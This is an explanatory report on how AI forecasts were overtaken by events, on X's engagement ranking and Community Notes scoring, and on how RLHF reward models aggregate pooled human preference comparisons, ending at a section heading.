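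### Forecasts that events overtook

Many of the shorter-term AI forecasts that have now resolved were too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with what different groups had expected. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

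| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most LEAP forecasters: share of work tasks assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
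| LEAP experts, spring 2026: longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Metaculus, 2023: weakly general AI | January 2026 | Question still open in late 2026 |

Task lengths in the fourth row are the time a human expert would need. The evaluation group METR published the new result three days before the survey closed, and the best model had already made most of the progress the experts expected for the whole year.

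The maths forecast missed by nearly three decades, and LEAP's experts had disagreed widely about it. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at about 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less. The optimistic quarter looks better now, but even they were not predicting that it would happen by 2026.

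Todd, who sits on the panel, made the same mistake. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

These errors are correlated. Todd attributes many of his own to not knowing, in early 2025, whether a recent acceleration would last. It did, and forecasts about maths, coding and revenue were all too low, much as all seven battleground states went to Trump in 2024. The errors are strong evidence that forecasters misjudged this acceleration, but weaker evidence that they always underestimate AI.

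The errors have gone in both directions. In 2023, forecasters on Metaculus expected weakly general AI too early. AI researchers had also been pushing milestones back. Of the 18 milestones that Grace and colleagues could compare with the 2016 survey, the later surveys put 15 further into the future. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Whether AGI as LEAP defines it arrives soon depends on the cost and breadth of AI's work as well as its best results, so nobody can correct the panel's forecast of 2050 by simply subtracting the recent error in maths.

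The groups have also responded to the surprises at different speeds. On Metaculus, the median forecast date for general AI moved more than two years earlier within 2026. LEAP's experts shifted much less on a ten-level scale of a technology's impact on society, where electricity is at level 8. In spring 2026, those who had also answered nine months earlier expected AI to reach level 8.06 by 2040, up from 7.86. Slow revision may reflect stubbornness or a sensible refusal to overreact, and there is no way to tell which while AGI is still in the future.

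### Forecasts by AI systems

In its first tournament of 2026, Metaculus (2026) compared 173 forecasting bots with professional forecasters on 297 questions that resolved between January and May, and the professionals did better. A bot's standing against ordinary participants depends on which participants are counted. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one of Metaculus' own bots placed 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. It also placed 37th among the 51 entrants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. By spring 2026, a newer bot ranked 33rd of 1,130 overall and 33rd of the 54 most active.

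The strongest bots appear to come close to the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that they closely match superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark, although the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. In one Metaculus Cup, humans took the top two places and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats this as a statistical tie, because luck plays a large part in any such contest.

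Adding bots to an aggregate should improve it if they forecast as well as the best people, but it also weakens the link between the number of participants and the number of separate opinions. Eleven of the bots in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools, and their scores were so close that chance could explain the differences. An aggregate that counted each bot as a person would give one model eleven votes. If it also gave more weight to recent forecasts, a bot that updated every hour would outweigh people, who update less often.

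AI forecasters with excellent records on elections or commodity prices have no more of a track record than people do on the date of AGI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and sees the next task as learning how far this success extends to less ordinary ones, such as conditional forecasts. Planners need many conditional forecasts. For example, they want to know how the chance of catastrophe would change if governments slowed development. Such a forecast can be scored only if the condition comes true, and even then nobody observes what would have happened otherwise.

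### How planners use the numbers

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods for strategic planning, cites the 2023 survey as a "median estimate" of a 50% chance by 2047. It treats such surveys as evidence of what people with direct knowledge of technical progress believe. But 2047 is the year in which the average of the fitted curves reaches 50%, and the median researcher's date could differ. The answers also date from October 2023, before the acceleration that surprised almost everyone.

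The review warns that wording can change the results substantially and that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Critics of the AI Impacts survey suspect that it attracted people who are worried about AI. Both could be true, since someone can expect rapid progress and fear it, but the respondents' answers alone can't establish either.

AI Impacts defends the survey partly as a record of opinion. People had often claimed that nobody who works in AI takes extinction seriously, and thousands of answers with a median of 5% are enough to refute that claim. This is the most secure use of any number in these surveys, because it doesn't depend on 5% being the right probability, and only an enormous response bias could overturn the conclusion.

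Using the same number as a forecast is riskier. AI Impacts argues that guessing is unavoidable because every AI policy already assumes something about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than a decision-maker's unstated guess. Grace and colleagues add that researchers know the technology well, though they may lack general forecasting skill. Todd's comparison gives this some support, because the experts predicted recent progress better than both the public and the superforecasters, though they still underestimated it.

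That is a good argument for consulting the aggregates, but not for planning around a single year. A funder who reads 2047 as the date might favour a research programme that needs fifteen years to produce results. On Metaculus' median, the programme would finish about a decade after the first general AI system. On the researchers' answer about occupations, it would finish with more than seventy years to spare. Half of that disagreement can't be attributed to anyone's knowledge of AI until someone asks the groups the same question in the same words. AI Impacts recommends treating its figures as rough estimates, and often following them up with more dedicated analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers.

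## Engagement ranking and volunteer ratings on Twitter and X

No later event will show whether a social media feed gave its readers what they wanted, as one would for a forecast. Twitter, renamed X in July 2023, infers what people want from what they do on the site. Its main feed, For You, ranks posts by how likely each reader is to react to them. A separate system, Community Notes, lets volunteers rate proposed corrections to misleading posts, and the public sees a correction only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

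### The engagement score

At the end of March 2023, Twitter published much of the code for its feed and, separately, the formula at its centre. No major platform had done this before, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* For each reader, the system first collected about 1,500 candidate posts, around half of them from accounts the reader followed, as Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, explain. A model trained on past behaviour then predicted the probability pₖ that the reader would take each of about ten actions, such as liking the post or replying to it. Each action had a fixed weight wₖ, and the post's score was:

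S = Σwₖpₖ

Twitter's recommendation algorithm gave a like a weight of 0.5, a retweet (sharing the post with one's own followers) 1, and a reply 13.5. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* also lists 12 for clicking through to a profile, and CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* reports 75 for a reply that the post's author then answers.

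Suppose the system is choosing whether to show a reader a friend's recipe or a post insulting the party she votes for.

| Action | Weight | Recipe: probability | Recipe: points | Insult: probability | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 30% | 0.150 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 6% | 0.810 |
| Total | | | 0.305 | | 0.840 |

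The insult scores almost three times as high, although she is far more likely to enjoy the recipe. The formula has no term for the content of a reply, so a furious reply adds as much as a grateful one. She could push such posts down by marking them "not interested", which had a large negative weight, but people in the middle of an argument may not think of it. If she enjoys a recipe and scrolls on without liking or replying, she leaves neither signal for the model to learn from, just as a satisfied chatbot user who ignores the feedback buttons leaves no rating.

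Part of the selection gap therefore occurs within a single user's activity. The model learns mainly from the moments when she reacted, which may be a poor sample of the time she spent reading.

Replies affect ranking less than their weight of 13.5 suggests, because the weights multiply predicted probabilities and replies are rare. In Li and Gao's dataset of 40 million posts about the 2024 US election, the average post drew 3.8 replies, 8.3 retweets and 39 likes. If the predicted probabilities were in the same proportions, replies would still supply about 65% of the points from these three actions while making up 7% of the actions.

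Some people also count for more than others. The code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, though Narayanan warns that this doesn't mean two to four times as many readers. On other sites too, a small share of users write many of the replies. Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, analysed 260 million comments on South Korea's largest news site and found that the most active tenth of commenters wrote half of them. Frequent commenters were also more likely to be hostile.

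On many platforms, one person's clicks affect what similar people see, and some users take advantage of this. For *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of such platforms. Of these, 32 said they had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds, so their clicks were closer to votes than to signs of what they enjoyed.

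### An audit of 806 feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension covered the screen while it collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then read the tweets from both feeds in random order and said which emotions the author of each tweet expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

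Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards a political out-group, by 0.24. In bell-shaped data, a shift of 0.47 would put the new average at about the 68th percentile of the original distribution. The tweets were also more partisan and made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Labels from GPT-4, a language model, gave similar results for the tweets' content, so the pattern doesn't depend only on how participants interpreted them.

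| Engagement feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The last row is the most direct test of the formula. People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices across all tweets, but for political tweets they preferred what they would have seen without ranking.

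The audit doesn't show that the weight on replies caused this. It compared whole feeds, it took place before Twitter published the weights, and Narayanan notes that platforms change their weights frequently. The chronological feed also contained only accounts the person followed, whereas the engagement feed included strangers, who may post angrier or less welcome things. The participants were volunteers, who were younger than the Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% compared with 43%). Each person's two feeds came from the same account, so the difference between them is real for these users, but it could be larger or smaller for others.

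More recently, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch between users' values and their feeds. The study surveyed 715 American users about what matters to them and measured the values expressed in the posts in their feeds. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into For You than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The researchers trace this to the users themselves, who engaged more with posts they disagreed with. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes Epstein describing a "feedback loop of outrage baiting", in which angry replies bring more posts of the kind that provoked them.

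### Stated and revealed preference

A person's revealed preferences are what her behaviour suggests she wants, and her stated preferences are what she says she wants. To see what a feed based on stated preferences would look like, Milli and colleagues took the twenty or so tweets that each participant had judged. They scored a tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores.

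The resulting feeds were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feeds. But they also favored the reader's own side more. Almost all the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents, and almost all the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own group. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feeds.

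This drawback may be avoidable. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores, and Milli and colleagues tried breaking ties in favor of tweets that didn't express hostility instead of at random. That greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. The pool of tweets was also very small, and the engagement algorithm had chosen about half of it. A platform with thousands of posts to choose from might find civil ones from the other side that readers would welcome.

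There is still a good case for using revealed preferences. Few people answer surveys or use controls such as "not interested", so platforms rarely see stated preferences, and a feed built on them would have its own selection gap. In Twitter's internal experiments, people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed. People may also describe themselves as more high-minded than they are, and a reader who asks for long reports on trade policy might find a feed full of them boring.

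*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* tests part of this defence. People were more likely to choose and enjoy recommendations based on what they actually wanted than those based on what they ideally wanted. But they felt the second kind was a better use of their time, and it made them more willing to pay for the service and more inclined to use it again. If they acted on those intentions, a company that counted clicks would favour the first kind and one that counted renewed subscriptions would favour the second, although both would be measuring revealed preferences.

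Behaviour is also weaker evidence if the feed has changed it. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 Americans to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased people's engagement and moved some of their political opinions in a conservative direction, while switching away from it had no comparable effect. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which the feed had no significant effect on polarisation. To the extent that feeds shape opinions, later clicks partly reflect what the feed showed people earlier, so they aren't independent evidence that it showed them the right posts.

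Another option is to let people set the weights. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, in which users controlled how much their feed favoured posts expressing values they chose. The resulting feeds matched their stated values and differed substantially from the engagement feeds. Epstein told Stanford HAI that a similar tool, a browser extension, is not a cure-all because it could produce feeds that merely echo people's tastes.

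### How X ranks posts now

X still adds up weighted predictions, now about sixty of them, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X published in August 2026. A like is still worth 0.5, while the weight for a reply has fallen from 13.5 to 5. Copying a post's link has a weight of 20, and reporting the post has a weight of −234. The system then adjusts the total, for example by multiplying the scores of posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow by 0.75 and marking down repeated posts by the same author.

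With the new weights, the recipe would score 0.22 and the insult 0.33, so the insult would still come first, but by much less. In Li and Gao's election data, the share of points from replies would fall from about 65% to 41%. However, the weight on a reply rises to 20 for an original post when the reader and the poster follow each other, so friends' arguments may do better than they did in 2023.

The code also adds 0.004 points for each second that a person is predicted to spend looking at a post. This gives some weight to people who read without clicking, whereas the old formula gave them very little. But 125 predicted seconds add only as much as a like predicted with certainty, and viewing time is even more ambiguous than a reply. Narayanan had praised the 2023 formula for apparently ignoring viewing time, because people stare at things they would never choose to see.

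Cutting the weight on replies may not improve the feed much. Li and Gao rebuilt a simplified version of the 2023 ranking system and simulated how it would spread posts that link to reliable and unreliable news sites. The August 2026 weights ranked posts in almost the same order as the 2023 weights, with a rank correlation of 0.995, and did not significantly change the relative exposure of unreliable sources. Halving the 2023 weight on replies slightly favoured unreliable sources. Among posts with the same total engagement, those linking to unreliable sites had fewer replies and more retweets. Replies made up 33% of all replies, retweets and quotations for unreliable sites, compared with 46% for reliable sites.

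Li and Gao conclude that replies are a sign of thought, since a person has to read the post and write something, while a retweet takes one click. This conflicts with Epstein's account of replies as a sign of outrage, but both can be partly right, because a reply takes effort whether or not its author is angry, and a post can link to a reliable newspaper and still infuriate people. Li and Gao's simulation covered only four types of action, so it can't show the effect of the full set of weights. Their preferred remedy is to mark a post down unless it is predicted to get enough replies and quotations, however many likes it might get. In the simulation, this reduced the share of exposure that went to unreliable sources by up to 8%, but it wouldn't help a reader who keeps getting insults because she answers them.

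### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Users can join as raters if they have an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent rule violations (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026, *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*). Raters with a reliable record can write notes, which are short corrections or additions to a post, usually with links to sources. Other raters mark each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Meta and TikTok have since introduced similar systems.

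A simple majority would let the larger camp decide which notes appear. X instead uses a model that separates a note's helpfulness from its political appeal. In outline, it predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as:

rating = μ + aᵤ + bₙ + fᵤgₙ

Here μ is the average of all ratings, aᵤ is how generous the rater is, and bₙ is how helpful the note is. The last term, the rater's viewpoint fᵤ multiplied by the note's slant gₙ, is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The model has no information about anyone's party. It finds the viewpoints and slants that best fit past agreement and disagreement. X displays a note only if bₙ is high enough.

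Suppose two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1, "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and μ and aᵤ are zero for simplicity. Ninety raters from the first camp rate a note helpful and ten from the second rate it not helpful, so its average rating is 0.90. The model fits these ratings with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.5, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If 70% of each camp rates another note helpful, its average is only 0.70, but it has no slant, so its helpfulness is also 0.70 and it ranks above the first note.

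In this example, helpfulness is the midpoint between the two camps' average ratings, so a camp gains nothing by having more raters. The real model treats notes with few ratings more cautiously, so numbers still matter somewhat. The engagement formula doesn't stop a larger camp from having more influence. If ninety people reply to a post in delight and ten in fury, the model learns from a hundred replies without separating the delighted from the furious.

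But the model can only balance the people who rate. Suppose 40% of everyone in the second camp would have found the first note helpful, but the ten who rated it were the camp's most committed partisans. If the first camp's raters were typical, a fair midpoint between the camps would be 0.70 instead of 0.50. The scoring rule can't recover this difference, just as the restaurant's review site couldn't recover the opinions of diners who never posted.

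### Who supplies the ratings

Nudo and colleagues analysed every public rating from January 2021 to early December 2025, about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people. A fifth of the raters gave about four-fifths of the ratings, an average of roughly 570 each, compared with 35 each for the others. The concentration increased as the system grew in 2022 and has hardly changed since.

Active raters also kept returning to the same authors. Among posts by accounts that researchers had labelled Democratic or Republican, the number of different authors whose notes a typical rater judged levelled off at about 430. It would have reached about 970 if raters had come across the same posts at random.

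Nudo and colleagues estimated raters' politics from the 18 million ratings of notes on those labelled accounts. Finding a note helpful when it calls a Republican's post misleading counts as a point against Republicans, and rejecting that note counts as a point for them. Each person with at least 30 ratings gets a score from −1 (Democratic) to 1 (Republican) based on the balance of these points. Raters leaned very slightly Democratic on average (−0.08), but the most active tenth were more polarised and leaned more towards Republicans.

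A standard measure of the separation between two groups rose from 2.8 in the least active tenth of raters to 4.2 in the most active. Values above 2 indicate two distinct groups, so even occasional raters were divided into camps. Some of the rise may be statistical, because a leaning calculated from 30 ratings is noisier than one calculated from 3,000, and noise blurs the boundary between groups. A rater who judges every note fairly will also appear to lean towards one party if the other party's accounts post more misleading claims. Nudo and colleagues cite earlier research which found that notes flag Republican posts more often, and that biased raters can't fully explain this.

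Polarised raters are also less of a problem here than in an ordinary poll, because the scoring model relies on ratings from people with clearly different viewpoints. A note that satisfies strong partisans on both sides has passed a harder test than one that satisfies two moderates. A more serious concern is that the system depends on a small number of these polarised raters.

### Removing the busiest raters

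X publishes its scoring code and data, so Nudo and colleagues could remove the most active raters and rerun the scoring. With all ratings included, 152,565 notes were visible to the public. Without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of those notes (3%) no longer had enough support to be shown. Another 7,768 notes lost the "not helpful" status that keeps them mostly hidden.

The researchers then removed up to 10,000 raters, less than 1% of the total. After the removal, the set of notes rated not helpful overlapped with the original set by only 69%, measured as the notes in both sets divided by the notes in either. Nudo and colleagues describe the system as structurally unstable.

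That description is fair for the larger removals, but 97% of public notes stayed public without the ten busiest raters. Removing very active people also removes many ratings, and some notes would have lost public status no matter whose ratings were removed. Comparing the results with a run that removed the same number of ratings from ordinary users would separate the effect of losing ratings from the effect of losing these particular people. The simulation also let every note change status, whereas X normally stops rescoring notes after two weeks. In reality, other volunteers might also have rated more if the busiest had stayed away.

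The simulations also can't show whether the notes that disappeared were good. A heavy rater may be a partisan who regularly attacks the same politicians or a volunteer who checks sources, and the program would lose both kinds.

### Benefits and delays

Community Notes is easier to check than the engagement score, because whether a post is misleading is largely a question of fact, and researchers can compare the crowd's verdicts with those of professionals. Several studies reviewed by Nudo and colleagues found that crowds can be about as accurate as expert fact-checkers, at lower cost. Others found that people across the political spectrum trust community notes more than labels from outside fact-checkers, and that a note generally reduces engagement with the post it corrects. Note-writers often rely on the work of professional fact-checkers, so these benefits come partly from professionals.

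The main drawback of requiring agreement is that most notes never appear. Only about 7% of the 2.2 million notes in the data were public. According to the review, the average delay before publication is more than 24 hours, by which time many people have already seen the post. Most misleading posts for which someone has written an accurate note never display it. The engagement formula, by contrast, can promote a post within minutes without any evidence that two people agree about it.

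Partisans can also exploit the need for agreement. When a rule requires both camps to approve a note, a group that controls one camp's ratings nearly has a veto. A study with artificial data, cited in the same review, found that a small group of dishonest raters could keep reliable notes from appearing.

Nudo and colleagues suggest limiting how much each person can rate, or giving very active people less weight. Either change would spread influence more evenly, but a strict limit would eliminate many ratings. If each person had been limited to 100 ratings, the active fifth would have supplied at most 26 million instead of about 147 million, and the total would have fallen by about two-thirds. Unless new volunteers made up the difference, even fewer notes would collect enough ratings to appear, and those that did would probably take longer.

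## What a reward model learns from pooled comparisons

Community Notes records who gave each rating, so its scoring model can separate broad agreement from the enthusiasm of one camp. Developers who train language models on human feedback usually ignore who made each choice and fit one reward model to the pooled choices of all their raters.

### From choices to scores

A rater typically sees a prompt with two answers and picks the one she prefers. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard way of turning such choices into scores, gives each answer a reward r and assumes that a rater picks A over B with probability:

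P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one whose reward is higher by 10 is almost certain to be. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. Each comparison adds −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) to the loss, and a neural network that computes r from the text is trained to minimize the total.

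The model treats disagreement as noise around a reward function that all raters share. If they share one, a 73–27 split for answer A over answer B means that A is better by 1 unit for everybody. But the same split could come from 73 people who always prefer A and 27 who always prefer B. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility function (how much each answer is worth to a person) of a "mythical" user who best explains everyone's choices.

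Suppose that sixty raters slightly prefer A, by 1 unit of utility, and forty strongly prefer B, by 10. Everyone picks their favourite and gives one label. Writing d for r_A − r_B, the loss is:

−60 log σ(d) − 40 log σ(−d)

This is smallest when σ(d) = 0.6, so d = ln(60/40), or 0.41. The reward model therefore scores A higher than B, although B is worth 3.4 units more on average. The calculation doesn't use the strength of the raters' preferences, so d would be the same if B's supporters preferred it by a tenth of a unit or by a thousand units.

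The number of labels each person gives does affect the result. If B's supporters label three times as often as A's, B gets 120 labels to A's 60 and wins by ln(120/60), or 0.69. In the weighting identity, w is the number of labels a person gives and x is 1 if they choose A. A's share falls from 60% to 33% even though no one has changed their mind. In this case the extra labels happen to help the answer with the higher average utility. If A's supporters had instead labeled three times as often as B's, A's lead would have grown to 1.50.

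Pooled labels partly reflect how strong preferences are if raters sometimes pick the answer they like less. Suppose each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own utilities. A's supporters then pick A only 73% of the time, while B's supporters almost always pick B. If each person gives one label, A gets 44% of the labels and the reward model scores B 0.25 higher. But nobody can pick B more than 100% of the time, so stronger feelings among B's supporters soon add almost nothing to B's share. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example with a 70–30 split in which A gets at least 51% of the labels however strongly the other 30% feel.

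Aouad and colleagues also derive a general formula for the case where rewards are linear in an answer's features and feature differences follow a bell curve. The fitted reward is proportional to a weighted average of the raters' preferences, where each rater's weight is the average variance of her choices. People who are nearly indifferent choose unpredictably, so they get a large weight. As a preference gets stronger, the weight eventually shrinks only about as fast as the preference grows, so a very strong preference counts about as much as a strong one. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the people who care most are ignored.

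### The link to Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when there are more than two answers and raters compare all pairs equally often, pooled fitting ranks the answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by its average win rate against the alternatives. This happens because minimizing the loss makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Raising an answer's reward raises its predicted wins, so the answer that won more often must have the higher reward.

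Their counterexample has three answers:

| Answer | Utility | Average utility | Wins against the others | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 1.03 |
| B | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% | 1.17 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% | 0 |

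A has by far the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. The reward model still ranks B first because B wins so many comparisons with C. Without C, A would lead B by 0.41, as in the two-answer example. A developer can therefore reverse the order of two good answers by adding or removing a bad one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which aid low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which slightly pleases the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

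Pooled fitting ranks answers by average utility under some conditions, for example when raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. Deviations caused by careless mistakes might meet this condition, but those caused by political disagreement probably don't, because people split sharply over some answers and agree about others.

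No other way of fitting the same data can solve the problem in general. If half the raters value B 3 units more than A and the other half value it 1 unit less, B is better by 1 unit on average. If half value it 1 unit more and half value it 3 units less, B is worse by 1 unit on average. When everyone picks their favourite, the labels split evenly both times, so even unlimited data can't distinguish the two cases.

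Average utility is itself a debatable target. It assumes that different people's utilities can be measured on the same scale, and it gives a lot of power to people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such preferences could be dangerous, so discounting strong preferences is sometimes a safeguard.

### How far training can fall short

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by an alignment method's distortion. This is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations of users. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with utility differences multiplied by a number β. A higher β means more consistent choices. If each user gives a single comparison, then even with unlimited users no method can guarantee a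 distortion below:

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

If people pick a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. The bound grows with β because more consistent choices reveal less about how much people care.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves this bound. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, rather than giving each answer a score. For RLHF, Gölz and colleagues prove only a weaker guarantee, the square of the bound, which is about 5.5 here. Even that applies only if training can move the language model any distance from its starting point, and developers usually limit this distance.

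With such a limit, RLHF's result can depend heavily on which answers raters compare. In an example adapted from the proof, a chatbot can answer a question thoroughly, briefly or with a joke. For 96% of users, the thorough answer is worth 1, the brief one 0.22 and the joke 0. For the other 4%, the joke is worth 1 and the other answers 0. With β at 4.6, the joke beats the thorough answer in 4.9% of comparisons, and the brief answer beats the thorough one in 4.6%. If raters compare the joke and the brief answer only with the thorough one, the reward model will rank the joke above the brief answer, even though raters would pick the brief answer over the joke 70% of the time.

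This mistake is harmless if the chatbot can learn to answer thoroughly, since thorough answers get the highest reward. But if it almost never wrote thorough answers before training, and has to stay close to its starting point, training can only shift it between the other two kinds of answer. It then learns to tell jokes, and average utility is 0.04 instead of 0.21.

In constructions like this one, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if developers can choose the two answers in a pair jointly rather than drawing each independently. Adding many copies of an answer has the same effect as comparing it more often. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) addresses duplicates by deriving bounds that depend on the number of features describing the answers, a number that copies don't change.

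These are worst cases, and ordinary populations may do much better. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can get when the compared answers come from the model that training starts from, a setup that would rule out the mismatch in the joke example. But they also assume that raters are a random sample of users, and any selection bias adds to the error.

### Raters who exaggerate

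In the noisy version of the two-answer example, A's sixty supporters picked A 73% of the time, and A lost. If they hid their hesitation and always picked A, it would get 60% of the labels and win by a reward margin of 0.41. B's forty supporters could gain little by doing the same, because they already pick B almost every time.

Fitting a separate reward function to each rater and adding them up does not remove the incentive to exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters. The first can be pictured as caring only about detail and the second only about warmth. One answer has 0.5 units of each, and the other has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. If both raters are honest, the balanced answer wins by 1 to 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, the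 two raters' scores for warmth cancel out and the detailed answer wins by 0.75 to 0.5. She gains 0.25 and the second rater loses 0.5. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average utility. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either always follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies two families of strategyproof methods. One follows a rater drawn at random, and the other takes a separate vote on each question the model will face. Both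 ignore how strongly people feel, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating. In the two-answer example, following a random rater would choose A 60% of the time, and a majority vote would always choose A.

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around their own impossibility result by relaxing the requirement. Their algorithm estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of an answer, and then trains the model cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. A rater whose dislike of warmth already puts them below the median can't lower it by exaggerating that dislike. The possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons each rater supplies.

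The guarantee needs strong assumptions. Rewards must be linear, and the model must be able to vary each feature independently of the others. The proof that the algorithm approaches the best average utility also assumes that the median preference is close to the mean. If sixty raters are at +1 and forty are at −10, the median is +1 but the mean is −3.4, and adding more raters in the same proportions doesn't close the gap. Kleine Buening and colleagues support the algorithm with proofs rather than experiments.

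The median helps with uneven participation because a rater who labels three times as often still contributes one set of preferences. This works only if developers know who produced each label, and a determined rater could still gain extra weight by opening several accounts.

Other researchers propose paying raters in ways that make honesty profitable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers auction-style payments and older schemes for eliciting honest opinions when there is no correct answer to check. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) argues that most such schemes cover only a single round of feedback, whereas workers who return repeatedly have more opportunity to manipulate the platform. None of these proofs can show how often raters actually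 exaggerate. About a third of the social media users in Fedorova and colleagues' survey had tried to influence other people's feeds, but paid raters may not care what the finished model says.

### Repairs and the values behind them

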